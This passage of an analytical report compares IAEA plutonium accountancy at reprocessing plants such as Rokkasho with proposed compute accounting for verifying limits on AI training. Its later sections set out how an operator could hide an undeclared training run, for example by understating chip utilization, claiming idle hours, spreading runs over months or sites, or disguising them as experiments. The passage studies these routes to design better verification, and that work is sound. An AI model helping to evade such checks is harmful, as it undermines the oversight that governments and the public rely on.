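The Office of Technology Assessment applied the factor to a plant of Rokkasho's size. It assumed that the plant reprocesses 800 tonnes of fuel a year containing 0.8 percent plutonium, or 6,400 kg of plutonium a year. If the error in the yearly balance is 1 percent, σ is 64 kg. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95 percent probability is 3.3 times as much, or 211 kg, which is 26 significant quantities.

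The assumed error of 1 percent was the IAEA's own figure for what a reprocessing plant should be expected to achieve, according to Lyman (2005) in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* If the plant could reduce the error to 0.2 percent, the detectable loss would still be about 42 kg, or five significant quantities.

The table extends the calculation to smaller plants and shorter periods. It includes only errors in measuring the plutonium that flows through the plant. The monthly figures are too optimistic because they omit the error in measuring the plutonium inside the plant at the start and end of each month.

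| Spent fuel (tonnes a year) | Yearly balance, 1% error | Yearly balance, 0.2% error | Monthly balance, 1% error | Monthly balance, 0.2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 kg | 1.6 kg | 0.7 kg | 0.1 kg |
| 100 | 26 kg | 5 kg | 2 kg | 0.4 kg |
| 800 | 211 kg | 42 kg | 18 kg | 4 kg |

At a plant the size of Karlsruhe, a yearly balance with ordinary measurement error was just good enough to detect 8 kg. At the largest plant, 8 kg is only an eighth of σ, so the chance that it sets off the alarm is about 6 percent, only slightly higher than when nothing is missing. To meet the goal with one balance a year, the operator would have to keep σ below 2.5 kg, about 0.04 percent of the throughput.

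Inspectors can also lower the alarm level and accept more false alarms. Suppose they can detect a loss of 16 kg with 95 percent probability at a given plant. Halving the alarm level would give them a 79 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, but would raise the false alarm rate from 5 to 21 percent. Lyman favored accepting more false alarms, arguing that people had done so at airports for the sake of security after the attacks of September 2001. Lowering the alarm level would help at a medium-sized plant. At the 800-tonne plant with a 1 percent error, however, a 90 percent chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would mean false alarms in 88 percent of the years when nothing was taken.

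### How good the measurements could become

In the late 1980s, European safeguards laboratories drew up a list of target values, the errors that a good laboratory should achieve in routine work. For one common instrument used to measure the plutonium concentration in the input accountability tank, the targets were 0.6 percent for random errors and 0.3 percent for systematic errors.

The systematic error, though the smaller figure, matters more over a year. Random errors are sometimes high and sometimes low, so they largely cancel over hundreds of batches. A systematic error, or bias, shifts every measurement in the same direction. In a plant handling 6,400 kg of plutonium a year, a bias of 0.3 percent in the input measurement adds up to 19 kg, more than two significant quantities, even though the laboratory would have met its target.

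IAEA specialists acknowledged in 1993 that measurements of solutions still had biases of more than 1 percent, about ten times their target. Moreover, most tests of laboratory performance had used clean, unirradiated samples, often handled by the best analysts available.

The list has since grown into an international reference, most recently the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). *International Target Values*, a paper on the reference's regular revision, explains that inspectors, operators and laboratories use it as a benchmark for their own performance. Smaller errors in single measurements do not automatically make the balance of a whole plant more accurate, because the balance also depends on residues in pipes and plutonium in waste. According to Lyman, the IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant's balance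 was 1 percent in 2001, the same as in 1990.

### A goal that grew with the plant

The IAEA had known for some time that it could not detect 8 kg at every plant by accounting, so through the mid-1980s it used a more lenient standard, the accountancy verification goal. This was 8 kg or 3.3 percent of the plant's yearly plutonium throughput, whichever was larger. The 3.3 percent is the factor derived above multiplied by a 1 percent measurement error.

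For a plant reprocessing up to 30 tonnes of fuel a year, 3.3 percent is less than 8 kg, so the goal never rose above 8 kg. Of the plants then under full safeguards, only Tokai was larger, and its goal was about 24 kg. At the 800-tonne plant, the goal would have been 211 kg. A loss of 100 kg there, enough for a dozen bombs, would have had slightly less than an even chance of triggering the alarm, but inspectors could still have reported that the plant met its accountancy goal.

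The IAEA phased out the standard, and its revised criteria of 1991 do not mention it. Lyman notes that some people saw this as a move toward stricter accounting, but he suspected that it also concealed how little conventional accounting could detect. The official aim was still to detect 8 kg, but in practice the IAEA judged its success at a plant by whether inspectors had completed a detailed list of tasks, such as checking records, counting items and taking measurements. Such a list helps in managing inspections, but an agency can complete every task without knowing how much plutonium could have disappeared.

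### Closing the books every few days

A single yearly balance would also come too late to meet the goal of detection within one month. LASCAR recommended near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), which uses frequent balances and had been studied at Tokai since 1978.

The operator measures the plutonium entering and leaving, as before, but cannot empty the equipment each time to see what is in it, so staff estimate the contents from instruments, samples and computer models. At the British THORP plant, the process equipment could hold nearly 600 kg of plutonium. More than 80 percent of this might be in large tanks, where staff could measure it directly, but they had to estimate the rest.

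Short periods help because less plutonium passes through in each one. The 800-tonne plant handles about 120 kg in an average week. One percent of that is 1.2 kg, so a sudden loss of about 4 kg should be detectable. Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar calculation in 1990 and concluded that weekly stocktaking could detect the sudden loss of 8 kg even at a large plant. But Lyman, who summarizes Miller's paper, points out that a full stocktaking takes about a week, so no operator could do one every week.

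The estimates of how much plutonium is in the equipment therefore have to be very accurate. THORP's designers hoped to know this amount to within about 2 kg. If this is one standard deviation, and the errors at the start and end of a period are independent, they contribute 2.8 kg to the σ of each balance. The detectable loss is then more than 9 kg, even if the operator measures the flows perfectly.

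#### The baseline

Before looking for losses, inspectors need to know what the plant's MUF values look like when nobody is taking plutonium. They collect a long series of these values while the plant is being commissioned, first with unirradiated fuel and then with spent fuel. Deviations in this period should come from measurement errors and from plutonium that sticks in pipes and tanks. Inspectors can then allow for these effects, so that they don't mistake a tank gauge that always reads slightly high for a loss in later years.

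A dishonest operator could exploit this by secretly adding and removing small amounts of material during commissioning, making the plant's normal errors look larger than they are, and later hiding a real loss among them. The IAEA planned to compare unusually large MUF values with the target values and with results from similar plants in other countries, but there were very few similar plants, and most had a unique design.

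#### Adding up the balances

A theft of half a kilogram a week will not show up in any one balance, so inspectors also add the MUF values together. Suppose that random errors in measuring the flows give each balance a σ of 3 kg, and that there are 36 balances in a year. These errors partly cancel, so the σ of the total grows only with the square root of the number of balances, reaching 3 × √36, or 18 kg, by the end of the year. A steady loss of 1 kg per balance adds up to 36 kg over the same period. The loss becomes easier to detect as balances accumulate, but by the end of the year it exceeds four significant quantities, and a simple alarm at 1.645σ would still have only a 64 percent chance of detecting it.

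Another limit of adding up the MUFs from each period is that the total for a year is just the ordinary yearly MUF, because each period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock and the stocks in between cancel.

Frequent balances therefore cannot remove a bias in the measurement of the year's receipts. If a bias appears after commissioning, the total discrepancy grows at a steady rate, as it would with a steady theft. Frequent balances do give information about when the discrepancy began and how it developed.

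#### Page's test

Page's test uses this information by keeping a running score. In its usual form, inspectors take the previous score, add the latest MUF and subtract a fixed allowance k. If the result is below zero, they set the score back to zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + MUF − k)

The alarm goes off when the score passes a chosen level. For example, if the allowance is 1 kg, the alarm level is 7 kg and six balances have MUF values of 2, −3, 3, 4, 2 and 3 kg, the scores are 1, 0, 2, 5, 6 and 8. The alarm goes off at the sixth balance, although no single MUF exceeded 4 kg. Earlier results stop affecting the score whenever it returns to zero, which makes the test sensitive to a recent change. Inspectors can adjust the allowance and the alarm level to look for large losses over a short time or small losses over a long time.

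Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If inspectors tested each of 36 independent balances at the 5 percent level, they would have an 84 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the yearly rate at 5 percent, they have to raise the alarm threshold, which reduces the sensitivity they gained. Running several tests on the same data also raises the false alarm rate.

#### Sudden and gradual losses

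The IAEA's report on the Tokai trials of 1978 to 1981 explained that this might still be manageable because no check has to be both quick and highly accurate. Someone who removes a large amount at once has to falsify the records by a large amount, so a quick, rough check is enough. Inspectors need accurate measurements to catch someone who removes small amounts over many months, but they have time to make them.

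This reasoning works less well as plants get larger. At the 800-tonne plant, 8 kg is about 6.5 percent of a week's plutonium, and quick measurements may well detect a loss of that size. But 8 kg is only about 0.13 percent of a year's plutonium, so the same loss spread over a year would be smaller than the bias in many of the measurements, however long inspectors spent on them.

#### NRTA at Rokkasho

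The planners at Rokkasho originally planned monthly checks to meet the one-month goal. But the plant's sampling system could not draw from many vessels at once, so inspectors could not collect enough random samples on a single day. According to Johnson and Ehinger, the solution was to check the contents about every ten days, with fewer samples each time, when most of the plutonium was in vessels that inspectors could verify. Instruments inside the tanks continuously measured volume and density, but not plutonium concentration. To estimate what the other equipment held, the operator built a scale model with an extraction column and a plutonium evaporator. Plutonium left in the piping was harder to estimate.

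### Published estimates of what NRTA can detect

Several groups estimated the sensitivity of these methods before or during the forum. The Office of Technology Assessment cites Avenhaus and colleagues (1984), Gupta and colleagues (1985) and a 1987 paper on THORP by Marsh and colleagues.

| Estimate | Method and assumptions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Avenhaus, 1984 | NRTA, up to ten times as sensitive as conventional accounting | 15–30 kg |
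| Gupta, 1985 | NRTA, sudden loss | 17 kg at best |
| Gupta, 1985 | NRTA with Page's test, gradual loss | 24 kg |
| Marsh, 1987 | Yearly balance at THORP after washing out the equipment, with a σ of 6.7 kg | 22 kg |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is an uncertainty and the last is 3.3 times the σ that Marsh and colleagues gave. But they are all between about two and four significant quantities, which is far better than 26 but still short of the goal. Some specialists thought inspectors might eventually be able to detect a sudden loss of 8 kg at an 800-tonne plant.

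None of these estimates came from a large plant in operation. The one for THORP was a design target, and it came with a warning that the plant might not achieve it. The target of 6.7 kg would have been less than 0.1% of THORP's yearly plutonium at full capacity, so the designers hoped to do more than ten times better than the IAEA's standard figure.

### What the forum knew

The forum publicly concluded that techniques for effective safeguards existed, according to Kurihara's 1992 summary. In 2010, Johnson, who had headed the IAEA's Rokkasho project, and Ehinger wrote that the forum had recognized that the available measurements were not sensitive or reliable enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity in time.

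Both accounts can be true. The forum's experts knew that accounting would fall short at this scale, and they expected other measures, above all process monitoring, to make up the difference. Process monitoring became the center of the approach at Rokkasho. The experts also asked for more accurate measurements, which suggests they thought the existing ones were insufficient.

Still, the forum's public conclusion left out the smallest loss that measurement could detect. A government official who read only that effective techniques existed could easily have assumed that inspectors would be able to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium at Rokkasho by measuring. The forum had little reason to keep the smallest detectable loss confidential, since critics could estimate it from the plant's capacity and the IAEA's standard error.

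### Can inspectors safeguard a large plant?

In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaigning group in Washington, Miller calculated that inspectors at Rokkasho could be confident of detecting a loss only if it exceeded 246 kg. This is higher than the 211 kg in the Office of Technology Assessment's example because he assumed a plutonium throughput of about 7,500 kg instead of 6,400 kg. Miller argued that the IAEA should treat its detection goals as standards that a plant has to meet. Otherwise, he thought, international safeguards would lose credibility, and states would have less reason to keep accounts strict enough to deter theft by their own employees.

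Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) went further, arguing that the system planned for Rokkasho would be unable to detect the diversion or theft of large quantities of plutonium every year. Cochran estimated that a state with a large plant could divert a significant quantity undetected in about a month. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) concluded that countries should not build or expand such plants until safeguards could meet their stated goals.

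These criticisms are not fully independent of one another. Lyman set out to update Miller's paper, and Kuperman and colleagues built on Lyman's. Miller also sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's study, although the panel did not necessarily endorse it. The 246 kg figure is Miller's calculation, which uses the IAEA's standard error and applies to a yearly balance with no other measures in place. According to Takano and Stronell in *Nuclear Crisis and Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, however, Kuperman presented it at a Japanese antinuclear group's symposium as the IAEA's own admission about what it could detect at a plant like Rokkasho.

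IAEA specialists rejected that premise. *Safeguarding reprocessing plants* (Shea et al., 1993) treated accounting, NRTA, surveillance and checks of the plant's design as connected parts of one approach. To divert plutonium undetected, someone would have to find a physical route out through the shielding, keep the instruments from registering the transfer, and make the accounts balance. Inspectors may have only a small chance of noticing a gap in the accounts but a good chance of noticing a pump running at the wrong time. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that judging safeguards by measurement accuracy alone underestimates them.

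But nobody could say by how much. Statisticians can calculate the chance that a material balance reveals a loss of 8 kg, but not the chance that inspectors have missed a hidden pipe or that an operator has found a convincing explanation for an odd reading. The IAEA's specialists therefore had a sensible argument but could not show that the whole system gave a 90 percent chance of detection. John Googin of Oak Ridge National Laboratory doubted that even an honest operator of a large plant always knows where all its plutonium is. He thought employees who knew the plant well could keep taking small amounts unnoticed.

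#### Results at Rokkasho

The debate about Rokkasho has relied more on assumed errors than on measured ones. Kuperman and colleagues quote Johnson's 2006 statement that even an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8 percent would leave the system far from the goal. With that error, the smallest detectable loss at 8,000 kg a year would be roughly 180 to 210 kg. But Johnson gave the error as an illustration, not as a trial result. In 2009 Johnson repeated the point with an error of 1 percent and wrote that the IAEA therefore needed additional measures, many of which inspectors could carry out during random visits at short notice.

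Kuperman and colleagues give one result from the plant, a total error of 6 percent for an instrument that measures plutonium mixed with uranium. That error applies only to the material the instrument measures, not to the plant's yearly throughput. If the instrument measured 20 kg of plutonium, for example, the error would be 1.2 kg.

They also write that the additional measures Johnson called for had not been implemented. That may be true of the random visits, but it cannot be true of additional measures in general, since Johnson and Ehinger had already described continuous monitoring throughout the plant in 2010. The two sides hardly disagree on the narrower question of accounting. Lyman had seen no report claiming that Rokkasho could meet the IAEA's detection goals, and Johnson said much the same.

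#### Losses at other plants

Accidents and residues have tested plutonium accounting at other plants, though not in the same way as a deliberate diversion would. In 2005 the operator of THORP discovered that a broken pipe had leaked about 83 cubic meters of solution, containing 190 kg of plutonium, inside the plant. Safeguards staff were the first to suspect a problem, but only about eight months after the leak began. Four years earlier, the operator and Euratom had described NRTA at the plant as fully operational. Lyman concludes that they were bluffing.

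The leak was probably not a fair test of NRTA. The pipe fed one of the tanks where the operator first measured the plutonium accurately, so the solution seems to have escaped before that measurement. To notice the loss, staff had to compare the measured plutonium with the reactor operators' calculations, which are much less precise. But a diverter would also look for the weakest point in the accounts. After the leak, the operator recommended a system for tracking material promptly, which suggests that the existing system could not do this in that part of the plant.

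At a factory in Tokai that made mixed-oxide fuel, by contrast, the accounts did show a gap, which had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The likely explanation was powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where the plant handled it. The instrument for measuring this residue had an error of about 15 percent, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg had disappeared. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million removing and cleaning the old boxes and installing new ones, and reported in November 1996 that the gap was below 10 kg.

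So even when the accounts reveal a large gap, inspectors may need years to find out what it means, far longer than the month the IAEA's goal allows. They also depend on the operator for access. The team that developed Rokkasho's safeguards considered open cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator the most important factor in its success. Lyman objects that safeguards matter most when a state does not want to cooperate. The IAEA could treat a refusal as a warning, but at Tokai it took publicity to end a refusal, even in a friendly country.

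## Setting a detection goal for computing

A detection goal for AI data centers would have to start from how much undeclared computing is enough to matter. For plutonium, that amount is based roughly on how much is needed to make a bomb. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous AI model, and the amount changes from year to year. Researchers have still proposed figures, because without a figure inspectors cannot tell whether a measurement error is too large.

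### Candidates for a significant quantity

Most proposals count operations (single additions or multiplications) and set a threshold for one training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the rules governments have already adopted. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Developers could still train models of any size under both rules.

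Some proposals for international agreements would prohibit large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them, including the one by Baker and colleagues, focus on verification methods and do not specify the threshold. The other four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

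| Proposal | Training prohibited above (operations) | Training licensed or monitored above (operations) | Speed prohibited above (operations a second) | Speed licensed or monitored above (operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | – | 16 H100 equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
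| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

The highest limit on training is a thousand times the lowest. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Miotti and Aguirre's speed limits range from the equivalent of 100 of these chips to 100,000.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP because they did not expect models trained with less to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and this left some margin for better algorithms. Strong models in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴, were slightly above this limit. By then, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. An agreement could not stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large modifications, so the limit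 for further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³.

The draft treaty also limits uninspected clusters to 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The authors assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, and run at half of that higher speed. The cluster would then need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the threshold for the ban.

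A limit on the number of chips that can go uninspected is useful only if inspectors can find groups of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten think that open sources, mainly satellite images, still reveal most sites of 10,000 H100 equivalents, but that detection gets much harder below that. Their figure rests on a single analysis and on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site. A site of this size, running at 40 percent of full speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Of about 20 million AI chips produced, Koopmanschap and Barten expect sales records to leave on the order of a million untraced.

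A third option is to prohibit a kind of work, for example by letting a site run existing models but not train new ones. Measurements from outside the chip may help to enforce such a rule. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected almost all hidden training on a single chip from the current it drew. Even so, the rule would need a minimum size. Baker and colleagues leave smaller users alone partly because sampling methods may not distinguish small violations from noise. At 40 percent of full speed, 5,000 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months.

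### Why the figures would go out of date

The IAEA has used 8 kg since the 1970s, but a threshold for computing would need revision far more often. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4, took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, just above the EU threshold. It estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or fifty times the threshold.

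Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep covering the same capability, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to drop after one year to about 3 × 10²⁴ at the slowest of these rates, and to less than 2 × 10²³ at the fastest.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might then take only 10²⁴. The EU and US thresholds do not cover computing used in this way. Barnett points out that if a dangerous level of capability required a lot of such computing, it might be feasible only at large sites that inspectors were already watching.

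Training spread over several sites creates a different problem. The 2026 paper *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a developer could divide a training run among cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up deposits. It also notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but inspectors would still be unwise to rely on a separate threshold for each building. They would have to add up a developer's work across all its sites.

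The draft treaty includes a way to keep its figures current. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from a council on which the United States and China each have a veto. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They see inspection as a way to watch the most advanced models so that societies can prepare defenses before others catch up.

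### Correct and complete declarations

Inspectors of data centers would start from declarations, as the IAEA does. Companies would report which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Baker and colleagues, adapting an IAEA framework, distinguish whether declarations are correct from whether they are complete.

A declaration is correct if the chips did the work it describes. Inspectors would also have to check that this work obeys the rules, since a company might accurately declare a forbidden model. A declaration is complete if it leaves nothing out, so inspectors would have to rule out both undeclared work at known sites and undeclared sites.

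A company that wants to cheat will look for the check that is easiest to evade, so a regime is only about as good as its weakest check. Small violations may also add up, for example if a company does half of a banned run at a known site and the other half at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this, for instance by halving the threshold for each check. Under a limit of 10²⁵, inspectors at known sites would then have to detect runs as small as 5 × 10²⁴.

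Compute accounting addresses undeclared work at known sites. In Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours (one chip available for one hour) remain for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that if a developer's verified workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centers, and none of them contributed to a banned run, then no such run took place there. Hidden sites need other methods, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) leaves them out of its scope.

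The balance resembles the one for plutonium:

unaccounted chip-hours = installed chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work − verified idle chip-hours

An account of chip-hours has no opening or closing stock, because a chip cannot save unused hours for later. Inspectors could therefore close the account every day without the difficult stocktaking that limits near-real-time accountancy at a reprocessing plant.

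### An illustration with 100,000 chips

The figures below are an illustration, not measurements from a real site. Suppose that a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that their average utilization, the share of full speed they achieve, is 40 percent. Over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.6 million ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations

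If the yearly balance has a standard deviation (σ) of 1 percent, as the IAEA expected at reprocessing plants, σ is 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations. The smallest undeclared use that inspectors can reliably detect is 3.3σ, the same multiple used for plutonium, or 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is about four times the EU threshold. A hidden run at the threshold, 10²⁵ operations, would set off the alarm only about 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when nothing is hidden.

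Monthly accounts catch a sudden violation. The site performs about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations a month, and σ for one month is 1.05 × 10²⁴, so a run of 10²⁵ operations within a single month is about 9.5σ. But if the operator spreads the run evenly over twelve months, each month's share is only about 0.8σ.

As with plutonium, adding up the twelve balances helps inspectors against independent errors, such as random noise in a meter, but not against a systematic error, such as a wrong estimate of the chips' full speed. The table shows the effect for a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations spread over the year. The 0.3 percent in the middle row is the standard deviation of an error that stays the same all year.

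| Error in each monthly balance | Yearly σ (operations) | Chance of an alarm | Smallest reliably detectable use (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% independent | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 86% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1% independent and 0.3% systematic | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 60% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 1% systematic | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | 20% | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |

If all errors are independent, inspectors can nearly enforce a 10²⁵ limit at this site. A fairly small systematic error removes much of that advantage.

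#### The largest site today

A site with 100,000 chips is no longer very large. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, each rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The next table compares it with the illustration, under the same assumptions of 40 percent utilization and a 1 percent error in each balance.

| | 100,000 chips | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a year | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
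| Smallest reliably detectable use, yearly balance | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Time the whole site needs for 10²⁵ operations | 2.9 days | 4.7 hours |
| Run of 10²⁵ within one month | 9.5σ | 0.6σ |
| Run of 10²⁵ spread over twelve months | 0.8σ a month | 0.05σ a month |

At Colossus 2, an undeclared training run as large as Grok 4's could go unnoticed in a yearly balance. Monthly accounts would not reliably reveal even a sudden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but daily accounts would, because the run would be more than 19 times the error for one day.

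More frequent accounts also mean more false alarms. If inspectors closed monthly accounts for each of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks and accepted a 5 percent false alarm rate per account, they would have about 59 false alarms a year. With daily accounts, they would have about 1,800. They could set the daily alarm threshold much higher, say at 5σ, and still catch a sudden run at Colossus 2, but that would not help against an operator who diverted a little computing every day.

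The gap is likely to widen. If the error stays at 1 percent, the smallest detectable use grows in step with a site's capacity, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Better algorithms also lower the threshold, whereas inspectors of a reprocessing plant look for a fixed amount.

### Could inspectors achieve a 1 percent error?

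Nobody has shown that they could. Baker and colleagues propose several ways of doing the accounts. In the simplest, inspectors work out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (full speed per hour × utilization)

The result depends heavily on the utilization that inspectors assume. Suppose they assume 40 percent at the illustrative site, but the operator has reached 44 percent without disclosing it. The declared work then takes only 91 percent of the chip-hours that inspectors allow for it. The accounts would still balance if the chips spent the remaining time on hidden work, which could total 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations a year, more than twelve times the EU threshold.

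Inspectors could protect themselves by assuming a higher utilization, such as 50 percent, which is common in training. But an honest operator that reached only 40 percent could not then explain a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators run their chips more efficiently, or checking whether the chips' power use fits the declared work.

Counting operations directly has its own difficulties. Training software often repeats a calculation because that is faster than retrieving the stored result, so the chips perform more operations than the training requires. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an operation, because an H100 works faster with 8-bit numbers. Throughput can also vary with the time of day, as it did by 1 to 2 percent when Meta trained Llama 3. Some of these effects would average out or shrink with better modeling, but the error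 from a wrong assumption about utilization would persist all year.

Idle time may be the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI reports that a data center's average power draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance. If inspectors at the illustrative site could not verify the operator's claim that a quarter of the chip-hours were idle, the operator could hide about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in those hours. Inspectors would need proof that the chips were off or idle.

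Inspectors could not do this work from outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Such estimates are useful for comparing companies, but their uncertainty is many times larger than any training run inspectors would be looking for.

### How computing differs from plutonium

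Missing plutonium still exists somewhere. At the fuel factory in Tokai, the operator could take apart the old glove boxes years later and recover much of the plutonium missing from the accounts. Nobody can recover unused chip-hours this way. If a meter fails for a day, inspectors have only the operator's records and any other instruments they installed. But an operator also cannot save idle hours for later, so a site's capacity in a given week limits the work it could have done that week.

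The models that chips produce can last indefinitely. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive. Barnett argues that a state that has trained a dangerous model may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy, even if it has. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it, so hiding the finished model is much easier than hiding the training.

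The IAEA's goal of detecting a violation within one month reflects the time a state would need to turn plutonium into a bomb. Using all of Colossus 2, a developer could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten days. If the aim is to stop a banned model before it exists, an alarm has to come within days, or within hours for a smaller run. A later alarm would not remove the model, but it could still deter a state that feared exposure.

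Computing also differs from plutonium because chips perform the same operations for permitted and forbidden purposes, while plutonium is a concern whatever its owner intends. Developers could hide a forbidden run among a great deal of legitimate work. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments, not to the final training of models. An honest declaration would therefore list many experiments, and an operator could present pieces of a banned run as experiments too. The accounts could still balance perfectly, so inspectors would need to examine the declared work itself.

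Computing has an advantage here because inspectors can rerun a computation and compare the results, whereas nobody can put the same spent fuel through a dissolver twice. Scher and Thiergart describe rerunning parts of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Suppose an operator covers up a run of 10²⁵ operations at the illustrative site by declaring invented work of the same size, about 0.8 percent of the year's total. If inspectors divide the declared work into equal pieces and rerun 380 of them at random, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one invented piece. At Colossus 2 they would need about 5,600 pieces, which is still feasible if each piece is small. The method does not depend on measuring the site's total output to within 1 percent.

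Inspectors could compare a rerun with the original only if the operator kept the data and recorded every random choice the software made, and if both sides rounded numbers the same way. A rerun also would not show how long the original work took, so an operator whose software is more efficient than inspectors assume could pass every rerun and still have chip-hours left for a hidden run.

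## Choosing a combination of inspection measures

Accounting alone could not meet the IAEA's detection goal at a plant the size of Rokkasho, so LASCAR's experts looked for other measures to use alongside it. The forum concluded that "appropriate combinations of the many possible techniques" would make effective and efficient safeguards possible, provided that inspectors examined and verified the plant's design in good time. Howsley and colleagues quote this conclusion in presenting the plant operators' view in the IAEA's *Nuclear fuel cycle and reactor strategies* (1997).

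### The seven recommendations

Ehinger and Johnson sort the forum's main recommendations into seven areas.

| Area | What the forum recommended | Problem it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Design information | The operator submits drawings and procedures early, and inspectors check the plant against them throughout its life | Accounts and cameras can miss a pipe that inspectors do not know about |
| Advanced accountancy | Near-real-time accountancy, more accurate measurements and unattended process monitoring | A yearly balance comes too late and can hide a large loss |
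| Containment and surveillance | Independent cameras, seals and detectors, with two separate systems where material is hard to reach | Inspectors cannot keep remeasuring everything in storage |
| Authentication | Proof that data from the operator's instruments are genuine | The IAEA has neither the money nor the space to duplicate every instrument |
| Data collection | A computer network that gathers and evaluates data, with access to the operator's accounts | Inspectors cannot read hundreds of signals by hand |
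| On-site laboratory | Analysis of inspectors' samples at the plant | Shipping radioactive samples abroad is slow and expensive |
| Research and development | The IAEA, the state and the operator keep reviewing what they still need | Some of the necessary tools did not exist |

Most of these measures are of little use alone. Inspectors learn little from a gauge on a tank if they do not know which pipes lead into it, and a seal on a store saves work only if somebody measured the contents properly first.

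An on-site laboratory can help several other inspection measures. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, can receive only small, dried samples from a plant in Japan. At Rokkasho, the IAEA and the Japanese inspectorate share a laboratory inside the plant, which can handle larger portions of the original liquid and return the leftovers to the process. Inspectors get results of the same quality sooner, and there are fewer opportunities to tamper with samples in transit. The operator has less shipping paperwork and handles fewer samples for the inspectors. La Hague and Sellafield also have on-site laboratories, according to Howsley and colleagues.

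### From the fuel pond to the product store

Ehinger and Johnson list 19 inspection systems at Rokkasho, which together cover nearly the whole route of the plutonium.

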